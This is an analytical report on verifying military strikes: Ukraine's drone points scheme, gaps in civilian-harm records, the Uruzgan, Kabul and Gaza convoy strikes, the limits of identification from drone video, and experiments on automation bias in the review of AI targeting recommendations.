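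The videos make the totals more believable than a unit's word alone. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops*, Ukraine's units and intelligence services reported more than 68,000 Russian personnel losses in November 2026, and Brave1 verified video in Delta for just over 51,000 of them, about three-quarters. The other reports may still be true, since a shell can kill someone whom no drone is filming. Brave1 is not an outside auditor, because it also came up with the competition.

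The analysts are well placed to catch a unit that claims a burnt-out truck as a fresh kill, but they see only what units choose to submit, so they are unlikely to learn of a dead civilian. To estimate how often crews hit the wrong person, the ministry would have to pick strikes at random from its mission records and look for the videos itself.

The points are also meant to change what crews attack. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, told the BBC. By then the government had raised the reward for killing a soldier from 2 points to 6, and Fedorov later said it was 12. Published values sometimes differ, and the current ones are secret. The Washington Post reported that officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding soldiers because Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of infantry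 forward.

A soldier called Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attack vehicles that are already disabled. Hitting a wrecked truck again mostly wastes a drone. Doing the same to people would be much worse, because the law of war protects soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight. A scheme that rewarded deaths more than serious wounds would encourage crews to kill them. The Washington Post describes the scheme as rewarding both, which is somewhat reassuring.

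The scheme can also reward restraint. One of the analysts in Kyiv told the BBC that capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one. Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that a points system can encourage soldiers to obey the law of war if the system itself stays within that law. For that to work, a unit should lose points for a bad strike, since a pilot who turns away from a doubtful target earns no points. Neither the BBC nor the Washington Post mentions a deduction for hitting the wrong target.

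Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* addresses a separate dispute over whether armies may offer rewards for killing at all. It examines whether the Russian and Ukrainian programmes amount to "outlawry", the old practice of putting an enemy outside the protection of the law. The prohibition on outlawry is hard to apply because the main treaties do not use the term.

The programme now also rewards reconnaissance missions, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Updated e-Points system*. If a reconnaissance crew's points depend on the strike that follows, the crew has an incentive not to raise doubts about the target, even though it is best able to do so.

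### What Israeli and American records leave out

To save time, the Israeli army reportedly stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets, but it could have checked a sample to estimate how often those strikes killed the wrong man. If the true share was near 10 per cent, checking 200 randomly chosen strikes would usually have given an estimate within about four percentage points of it. The army had checked a sample of names in much the same way before it approved the lists.

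On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces began striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence.

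When Airwars and the Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars takes this as an admission that the military can't tell which strikes used AI, but the quoted words concern only a single strike. The two answers are consistent only if the records don't mention the software, in which case "no indication" is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

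Without that information, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI. Recording it need not be difficult, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and staff could copy the notice into the strike file. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with a broader requirement. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the bill would require systems to record "target selection data and logic" and would set up a repository for failures and near misses. The House version was less specific, and in July it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

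### The cuts to American civilian-harm staff

Until 2025 the Pentagon employed people whose main job was to ask questions that targeteers might miss. Some of them worked as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. The programme shrank from a little under 200 people to about two dozen by the start of the war with Iran, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Its training and research centre went from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to an unreleased Pentagon document cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026) that the cuts had also removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Losing those specialists probably matters most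 for checking, because they could object before a target reached a commander.

Commanders had advised against most of this. When Hegseth polled them in early 2025, nine chose the mildest option he offered, a 65 per cent cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". ProPublica counted 16 such staff at the command, which said it needed at least nine.

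According to a transcript from Senator Mark Kelly's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, Cooper confirmed at a Senate hearing that the team had gone from ten people to one. He said the other nine had moved to different roles, but did not explain what they had done before. He also said that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people work on protecting civilians, and that this work had become part of the command's culture. Spreading the task has advantages, since an office of ten could hardly have examined 13,000 strikes. But an officer who both produces targets and watches for civilian harm is partly checking his own work.

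The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had also ended funding for a shared civilian-harm database, which had been on course to open in October 2025. The department may be failing to follow its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy partly agreed with the findings but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. In May, Cooper said the command had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and knew of one active investigation after the command had used 13,629 munitions.

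Some of the staff may return. ProPublica reports that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary, proposed in April to restart the programme with 70 full-time people, and that the commanders supported him. But in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

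The centre's remaining staff have developed an AI assistant that analyses data on civilians in an area. In an army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for an assessment by 97 per cent, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. If the saving held for all their assessments, nine people could produce more than seven times as many as 40 did before. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool, built with the help of Maven, gives civilians a "better layer of protection". The exercise figure does not show whether the assessments were right. If the assistant draws on the same records as the people who nominate targets, it will repeat any mistakes in them.

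## What live video can and cannot confirm

Watching a target for longer helps only if the video shows enough detail to identify it. Engineers have had a rough way to estimate this since 1958, when John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how much detail people need to find and identify an object on a screen.

### How much detail an observer needs

Johnson measured detail in line pairs, each made up of one dark bar next to one light bar. A camera that can separate more line pairs across the width of a target shows finer detail. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the thresholds at which a group of observers has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding.

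| Task | Line pairs across the target | What the observer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 (± 0.25) | Something of military interest is there |
| Orientation | 1.4 (± 0.35) | Which way it is turned |
| Recognition | 4.0 (± 0.8) | Its class, such as jeep or tank |
| Identification | 6.4 (± 1.5) | Which member of the class, such as the model of tank |

A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each line pair. Take a thermal camera whose picture is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 18 degrees, pointed at a person 0.75 m across. The width of the scene is:

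scene width = 2 × distance × tan(9°)

At 500 m the picture covers about 158 m at four pixels per metre. The person spans three pixels, or 1.5 line pairs, which is enough to detect them. At 100 m the picture covers 32 m, and the person spans 15 pixels, or 7.6 line pairs.

Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, later extended the thresholds into a formula for the chance of success at any level of detail. In the form that Sjaardema and colleagues give, for an observer with unlimited time, it is:

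P = r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

Here r is the number of line pairs on the target divided by the number needed for an even chance. For the same camera and person, the formula gives these results:

| Distance | Line pairs | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 1.5 | 83% | 5% | 2% |
| 200 m | 3.8 | Over 99% | 45% | 16% |
| 100 m | 7.6 | Over 99% | 93% | 64% |

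Even at 100 m, the picture does not show who the person is. Johnson's "identification" means only telling similar objects apart by their shape. Whether an attacker may lawfully target a man depends on facts such as whether he belongs to an armed group or has surrendered. If he is wearing ordinary clothes, a sharper picture may not show whether he belongs to an armed group. Identifying a tank comes closer to establishing that it is a lawful target, because civilians don't drive tanks. But the observer still has to work out whose tank it is, and Russia and Ukraine use some of the same models.

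Seeing a weapon would help settle a person's status, but weapons are much smaller than people. At 100 m, this camera shows a rifle one metre long and five centimetres thick as a line 20 pixels long and one pixel thick. A walking stick or a spade handle would look much the same. At 500 m, the rifle is four pixels long and a fifth of a pixel thick.

The percentages also assume that the observer has time to search. The full model multiplies them by a factor that grows with the time spent looking. If observers take ten seconds on average to find a target in a given scene, one who looks for three seconds has about a quarter of the chance that the percentages give. A duty officer following 16 feeds has less time to search each one, and so a lower chance of finding a target in it.

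### What makes the picture worse

Johnson did not expect anyone outside his own branch to use his numbers, and they do not account for most of the problems that arise in the field. His original paper left out clutter, meaning how complicated the scene is. Schmieder and Weathersby found in 1983 that observers needed 0.5 line pairs for an even chance of detecting a target in a simple scene and 2.5 in a heavily cluttered one. With the higher threshold, the chance of detecting the person at 500 m falls from 83 to 17 per cent.

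Camouflage has a similar effect. For thermal cameras and moderate clutter, a formula from 2004 that Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce puts the number of line pairs needed for an even chance of detection at:

N = 6 ÷ ΔT² + 0.75

ΔT is the temperature difference between the target and the background, in degrees. If the difference is five degrees, the image needs about one line pair on a person, which the example camera provides at around 765 m. If a thermal cloak cuts the difference to one degree, the image needs 6.75 line pairs, and the drone has to come within about 112 m.

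In the dark, crews have to use thermal cameras, which show heat but not colour or paint. O'Connor found in 2003 that observers needed a resolution of 7.5 line pairs to tell tanks apart in visible light and 11.5 in infrared, and suggested that the missing paint explained the difference. A painted emblem can also disappear from a thermal image if it is as warm as the surface around it.

Video compression discards fine detail to save bandwidth, and researchers have modelled the result as blur. Software cannot easily restore that detail. A 2008 test of programs that increase contrast found no significant improvement in recognition, perhaps because the camera had never captured the critical features. Interference can break up or freeze the picture, and a frozen picture shows only how the scene looked when the link failed.

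Zooming in shows more detail but less of the surroundings. For an even chance of identifying the person in the example, a picture 640 pixels wide can cover no more than about 37 m of ground, whatever the lens, so a child 40 m from that person would be outside the frame. A crew can zoom out to look for bystanders, but it then loses detail on the target, so it needs either a second drone or enough time to do both. Zooming also cannot show who is under a roof.

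Observers also differ from one another. In a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and numbers, individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. Valeton and Bijl found in 1995 that military observers tended to respond to a possible target, while civilians waited until they were certain. In a 1969 review of the research, Self noted that people spent too much of their search on the parts of a scene where a target seemed likely and skipped others. Which parts seem likely depends on what the observer has been told to expect.

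### Four hours over Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010 an American special forces team landed with Afghan troops near the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. In intercepted radio calls, Taliban fighters were told to prepare an attack. A gunship's crew found three vehicles a few miles away, heading towards the village, but could not establish that they were hostile. The crew of a Predator drone, based in Nevada, then watched the vehicles for almost four hours, until two helicopters destroyed them. The passengers were civilians from the Hazara minority, travelling together in the dark for safety from the Taliban. Village elders counted 23 dead, and the American military 15 or 16.

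Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, uses transcripts to follow the crew's conversation. The crew reported three rifles, and image analysts in Florida watching the same video agreed, but there were no weapons. When the analysts said they could see children, the crew disputed it, and after some negotiation the children were described as "adolescents". A scuffle beside a vehicle was interpreted as the possible use of human shields. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot said, "This is definitely it, this is their force."

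This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to read ambiguous evidence as supporting it. Afghan civilians and Taliban fighters both pray at dawn, so the prayer should not have changed the crew's estimate. The crew also did not treat a lack of evidence as a reason for doubt. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes a passage in which the sensor operator noticed on the infrared picture that the passengers all had a cold spot on their chests. The pilot explained that men there wrapped things in their clothes so that nobody could tell what they were carrying, which meant the crew could take not seeing a weapon as a sign of an attack, just as it would take seeing one.

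The vehicles' direction was the clearest evidence against the crew's theory. They had turned west, away from the village, and were 21 km from it by the time of the strike. The crew called this "flanking", but almost any route could be described that way.

The American inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the inquiry also blamed command posts for failing to analyse the situation and leaving the ground commander unclear about who was in the vehicles and where they were going. It credited the commander with "tactical patience" for letting events develop for several hours. Six officers received reprimands or admonishments.

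Holder, who published his report with Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on weapons, thinks the inquiry missed a deeper problem. Under the American rules of engagement, the strike counted as self-defence if the people in the vehicles showed hostile intent. The crew therefore looked for weapons, men of military age and tactical movement, but nobody gave them a similar list of signs that the passengers might be ordinary travellers. Holder does not accuse the crew of knowingly misdescribing civilians and concedes that one case cannot show how common the problem is.

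His claim that nobody considered the innocent explanation is slightly overstated, since the analysts in Florida saw the same video as the crew and correctly reported children. The error went uncorrected because the crew could dispute the analysts' reports and was in charge of talking to the troops on the ground. The analysts would have been more useful if they could have spoken directly to the commander who approved the strike.

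### Eight hours over Kabul

American forces watched their target for twice as long on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described the timeline at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). His forces had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, and a recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

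As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch when a white Corolla drove up at 8:52 a.m. They followed it for eight hours. At 4:53 p.m. a missile destroyed the car in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, killing three men and seven children, none of whom posed a threat.

The suspicion was reasonable at the start. McKenzie maintained that the first compound was an Islamic State site and said militants fired rockets from it the next day. But the observers then interpreted an ordinary working day as evidence for their suspicion. The men picked up bags and dropped each other off. At about 11:20, as they finished unloading bags and jugs, a report arrived that a cell leader somewhere in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, the men loaded the boot with items the observers took for explosives. The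 observers described a man who walked up to the car at the last stop as a "co-conspirator".

According to McKenzie's timeline, the car spent more than three and a half of the eight hours at a compound that housed an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International. The military learned only afterwards that the organisation was there. Aerial video could not have shown this from any angle, but a directory of aid offices might have.

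McKenzie said the strike "was not a rushed strike", but he also said his forces lacked the time to develop a "pattern of life", a picture of someone's habits built up over days or weeks. Although the observers followed the car for eight hours, they saw only one day of the driver's life and had no normal day to compare it with.

The check for bystanders was much shorter. The car reached the courtyard at 4:51, two minutes before the missile hit. CBS News reports that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who led the official investigation, said the strike team "100% did not pick up on the child." The team had been watching the car, but when it reviewed its footage after reports of civilian casualties, it found a few partly hidden forms moving in the courtyard.

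After the strike, the team also mistook a large fireball for a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had carried a bomb. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause. According to a New York Times article on the investigation papers, quoted in Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*, military analysts reported within minutes that civilians might be dead. Within three hours, they had concluded that at least three children had been killed. Analysts can therefore assess a strike quickly and correctly from drone video, though McKenzie and other leaders continued to defend this one for days.

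Said interviewed 29 people, including 22 who were directly involved. The public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law. It recommends procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during an operation, and a review of how teams check for civilians. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Said called the strike "an honest mistake".

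He also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique" and which was carried out under severe pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that the problem lies in the programme's basic methods. The pressure was real, but the observers over Uruzgan had made much the same mistake eleven years earlier, so the strike was less unusual than Said suggested.

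### The aid convoy in Gaza

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone fired on three cars belonging to the food charity World Central Kitchen and killed seven aid workers. They had just delivered food to a warehouse, on a route the charity had coordinated with the army. The Israeli army's inquiry, published four days later, found that the drone crew had earlier seen an armed man on one of the aid trucks. When the charity's cars left the warehouse, officers assumed gunmen were inside them. Somebody watching the video also mistook a bag for a gun.

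The drone fired its first missile within an hour of the first sighting of a gunman. Survivors moved to a second car, and the drone hit that one too, then the third. The cars had World Central Kitchen's logo on their roofs, but the army's inquiry found that the drone's camera could not show it in the dark. The army dismissed two officers and said the strikes had broken its rules. The charity called for an independent investigation because the army was examining its own conduct.

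The observers had watched trucks and cars enter the warehouse area and had to decide who was in each vehicle when it left. They guessed, and because of that guess they mistook a bag for a rifle. Even a correct sighting of a rifle would have proved little, because aid convoys in Gaza sometimes had armed guards to protect them from looters.

The army already had the plan for the convoy's route, which could have prevented the strike, but the people watching the video did not have it in front of them. In Minab, the record was wrong, and a current picture of the school would have exposed the mistake. A crew that compares live video with records of aid routes and protected sites has a chance of catching both kinds of error.

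### When the operator can see that the target is a civilian

Clear live video can help a drone pilot recognise and avoid civilians, but it can also help a pilot hunt them. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that short-range Russian drones had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson since July 2024. It found that the operators could see that the people they attacked were civilians. Using drones much like those that Ukrainian crews fly, they followed people on foot, in cars and on bicycles through live video and dropped explosives on them. They also struck ambulances. The commission concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Russia denies targeting civilians.

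### What a live view adds to a record

Live video is most reliable for showing whether something is there now. By Johnson's figures this is the easiest task, and it matters most for targets that move. The Israeli officers who bombed a house hours after their target had left could have avoided that mistake by watching the door, though video would not have shown whether he belonged on the list.

Live video also shows what people are doing, which can only be predicted from a file. A viewer can recognize a gun crew loading a howitzer or a soldier raising his hands to surrender, but only because those actions are distinctive. Men loading jugs into a car behave in much the same way whether the jugs hold water or explosives, and watching them load for longer would not have shown which it was.

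This is one reason visual confirmation probably works better on the Ukrainian front than it did in Kabul. Many of the targets are military vehicles, guns and soldiers in positions that most civilians have left, so recognising the object is most of what is needed to establish that it is a lawful target. A civilian car on a road behind the front is harder to judge. The Ukrainian pilot then has the same difficulty as the Predator crew, with less time and usually a cheaper camera. A software-drawn mark on the screen may add to the pilot's expectations.

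Live video is much better than stored records for detecting bystanders. The Israeli estimates of how many people were in a house could not show a family arriving that afternoon, but a camera over the street might have. The camera would still have missed anyone already indoors, so seeing no one in the courtyard is weak evidence that the house is empty.

Live video also lets an observer call off an attack, if the observer is looking at the right part of the picture and can reach the person controlling the weapon in time. In Kabul, two minutes would have been enough to call off the attack if anyone had been assigned to watch the courtyard instead of the car.

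## Automation bias when officers approve machine-made recommendations

The drone crews over Uruzgan and Kabul misread what they saw because they already had a theory about it. An officer who approves names or buildings from a list gets his theory from software and may not see the target. Automation bias would make him too ready to accept what the software recommends.

Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, complains that legal and ethical writers repeat the worry about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He and two colleagues have tested for the bias in Israeli military personnel, and other researchers have tested for it in American and Australian cadets. These studies found less automation bias than the testimony from Gaza suggests.

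### How approving can become a habit

Suppose an officer opens an entry on a list and finds a man's name with a high rating. The software has already picked him out of everyone in the database. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, says the central danger of such systems is that they determine which options reach a commander before he has weighed any alternatives. The officer could ask whether the man is a fighter, but it is easier to ask whether anything in the entry looks wrong. Psychologists call the pull of a first suggestion anchoring. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite research in which anchoring grew stronger when people working with AI had less time.

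The layout of a target list can add to automation bias. In an example from IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. Analysts can use the sources to check an entry, but when hurried they may take the ranking and confidence level as a sign that somebody has already checked it.

Approving an entry takes a moment, while checking it may mean opening intercepted calls and working out who has been using a phone. Refusing can be even harder, because an officer who turns down a name may have to tell a superior why, and he can't if he hasn't examined the evidence. The software's rating is enough to justify an approval. In the Gaza testimony, everyone accepted a woman's voice as a reason to refuse, but the officers did not say whether they had to justify other refusals. In *Do AI-Enabled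 Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe another motive for approving, which researchers call moral buffering. Someone who follows a machine's advice can share the blame for a bad outcome with the machine, or with whoever authorised its use.

Habits of this kind persist because officers often don't learn of their mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of the names are wrong and the check catches a fifth of those errors. An officer who checks 60 names a day will meet about six wrong ones and notice one. The software will seem to him to be right 98 per cent of the time, and a weaker check would make it seem even more accurate. B. and his colleagues reportedly relaxed their checks because the system was mostly right, and the army stopped finding out who had died in strikes on junior targets.

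Research on other kinds of automation suggests that a machine's past accuracy affects how much people rely on it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though it did better than humans overall.

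A long list strengthens each of these tendencies. An officer with three names to review has time to question one of them, but when fifty are waiting, questioning any one delays the rest. Talbert argues in War on the Rocks that armies under pressure increasingly treat human judgement as a bottleneck to remove.

### West Point cadets and the unknown aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in an experiment that Kahn and colleagues report in *What is Human in Judgment?* The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each.

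The cadet answered first. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave advice, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The cadet saw this adviser described on screen as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

For comparison, the researchers used 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education. These people had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; published in a journal in 2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

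The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice, if half were wrong | About 258 | About 796 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 7.8% | 18.0% |
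| Model's estimate for wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was wrong in about half the rounds. Their statistical model, which covers only those rounds and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, gives rates about twice as high. Cadets followed wrong advice roughly one time in twelve, and members of the public more than one time in six.

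The cadets did better under either calculation. They had also scored much higher in practice, getting 77 per cent of answers right. The public got 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice. But the gap between the groups remained in a model that adjusted for practice scores, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. These percentages are also calculated from all rounds, including those with wrong advice. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down good advice almost nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe given how sensibly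 they changed their minds in other respects. The count probably includes every cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it, and who therefore agreed with the AI. The researchers warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Aversion to machine recommendations can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement. This experiment, however, is not good evidence of how common such refusals are.

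The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public took little notice of either description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as well-judged trust, which it is if the description is true. In Gaza, the army reportedly told officers that Lavender was right 90 per cent of the time. An officer who adjusted his trust to the stated test results, as these cadets did, might have trusted the lists even more.

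It is unclear what made the cadets more careful. In the larger survey, people with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which would fit this pattern. However, when Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the public, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who followed wrong advice. Military training in general may have helped, or West Point may admit careful people.

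### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They wanted to find out whether people would defer more to intelligence from an AI or from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

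Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. Shereshevsky writes that the gap between human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the target.

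This is the best available evidence against the idea that soldiers naturally defer to targeting software. But it compares trust in two sources, and people can trust both too much. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of targets from human analysts and 80 per cent of those from software, when only 70 per cent of each are lawful. They would trust the software less than the analysts but still approve too many of its targets. To detect automation bias in the sense of over-reliance, an experiment has to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many are approved, as the West Point study did.

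According to the abstract, the explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations, as an army would hope. They also made people more willing to act on those recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are good. In research that Beck and colleagues cite, misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. For Lavender, an explanation might read "changed phones three times and moved house twice". An officer could find that convincing and forget that most people in Gaza had been forced to move.

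According to a reader's summary of the paper's tables in a comment under Schneier's post, the factors associated with approving more strikes included vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics. If that summary is right, it gives some support to B.'s remark that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. It also suggests that human checks will be weakest after an attack like that of 7 October, when an army is likely to be producing the most targets.

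### Labels on a video and numbers in a table

Dobos and colleagues tested a simpler form of advice on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting soldiers 500 metres away and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared, carrying a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainee could shoot by clicking the mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were incorrect.

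Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference, but what the stranger was carrying made a large one. If the published coefficients for the sharper version of the first set are read as an ordinary logit model, the standard model for yes-or-no choices, they imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle and about 29 per cent when he had a camera. So most trainees shot the man with the camera, and a correct label did not reliably stop them. In the second set nearly everyone decided correctly, so the labels could make little difference.

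The researchers had told the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. They also suggest that people prefer what they see themselves to second-hand information. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The trainees made many mistakes of their own, which shows that ignoring a machine does not guarantee good judgement.

Beck and colleagues studied advice that people could check with some effort. They gave 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen showed a figure attributed to an AI, and the workers judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

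The workers who had to type in a correction rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence that effort discourages people from correcting AI. The extra work did discourage corrections, but it also discouraged careless rejections of correct figures. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68 per cent against 66, though the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

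Wrongly approving a strike on a civilian is much worse than wrongly rejecting a fighter's name, because an officer can usually reconsider a rejection but nobody can reverse a strike. An approval process that makes rejecting a name more work than approving it would therefore lead to more civilian deaths, even if officers made the same total number of mistakes.

The workers spotted 82 per cent of mistyped figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. Hearing that a voice on a phone is female is like spotting a mistyped digit, whereas deciding whether a police clerk or an unpaid helper counts as a member of Hamas's military wing requires applying a definition. The workers' results suggest that reviewers would often get that decision wrong even if they were trying.

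The workers seem to have been trying. They spent about 55 seconds on a typical figure, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Workers who disliked AI and automation caught more errors than those who liked them. An army could use that finding when it chooses reviewers, though it might be tempted to choose people who like AI.

Professional reviewers might be less prone to automation bias than online workers. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), much of the evidence for the bias comes from people with no expertise or stake in the task, and studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker effects or none. But experts can still be misled. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. Across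 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it did leave the resulting estimates further from the truth.

### Why officers in Gaza may have acted differently

The cadets and the medical experts gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Someone who has just committed to an answer needs a reason to abandon it. An officer given a list of names has no earlier answer of his own, because he would not have thought of those people without the software. The bias may therefore be stronger in list approval than in the experiments. As a safeguard, an army could follow the experiments' order by showing reviewers the evidence about a person without the rating, asking for a judgement and only then revealing the software's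 recommendation, although reviews would take much longer.

Whether people see a recommendation before or after forming their own view cannot explain everything, though. The Israeli participants in *Black Box Warfare* presumably saw each recommendation first, as a user of the real system would, and they were still more sceptical of the AI than of human analysts.

The Australian trainees could also see the person, which B. could not. They could ignore the label and look for a rifle. Someone who has only a name, a rating and a voice has little evidence of his own for checking the machine's advice, and he would have to open the raw intelligence to get more.

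The experiments were also short. Participants judged ten aircraft or twelve clips, too few to fall into a routine, whereas B. checked dozens of names a day. The accuracy of the advice also differed. A cadet whose adviser is wrong half the time has a good chance of noticing the errors and becoming wary. If a list is 90 per cent accurate, ten names in a row will contain no errors about 35 per cent of the time, and checking the person's sex will miss most errors that do occur. Nobody has published an experiment in which soldiers review such a list for weeks without learning the results.

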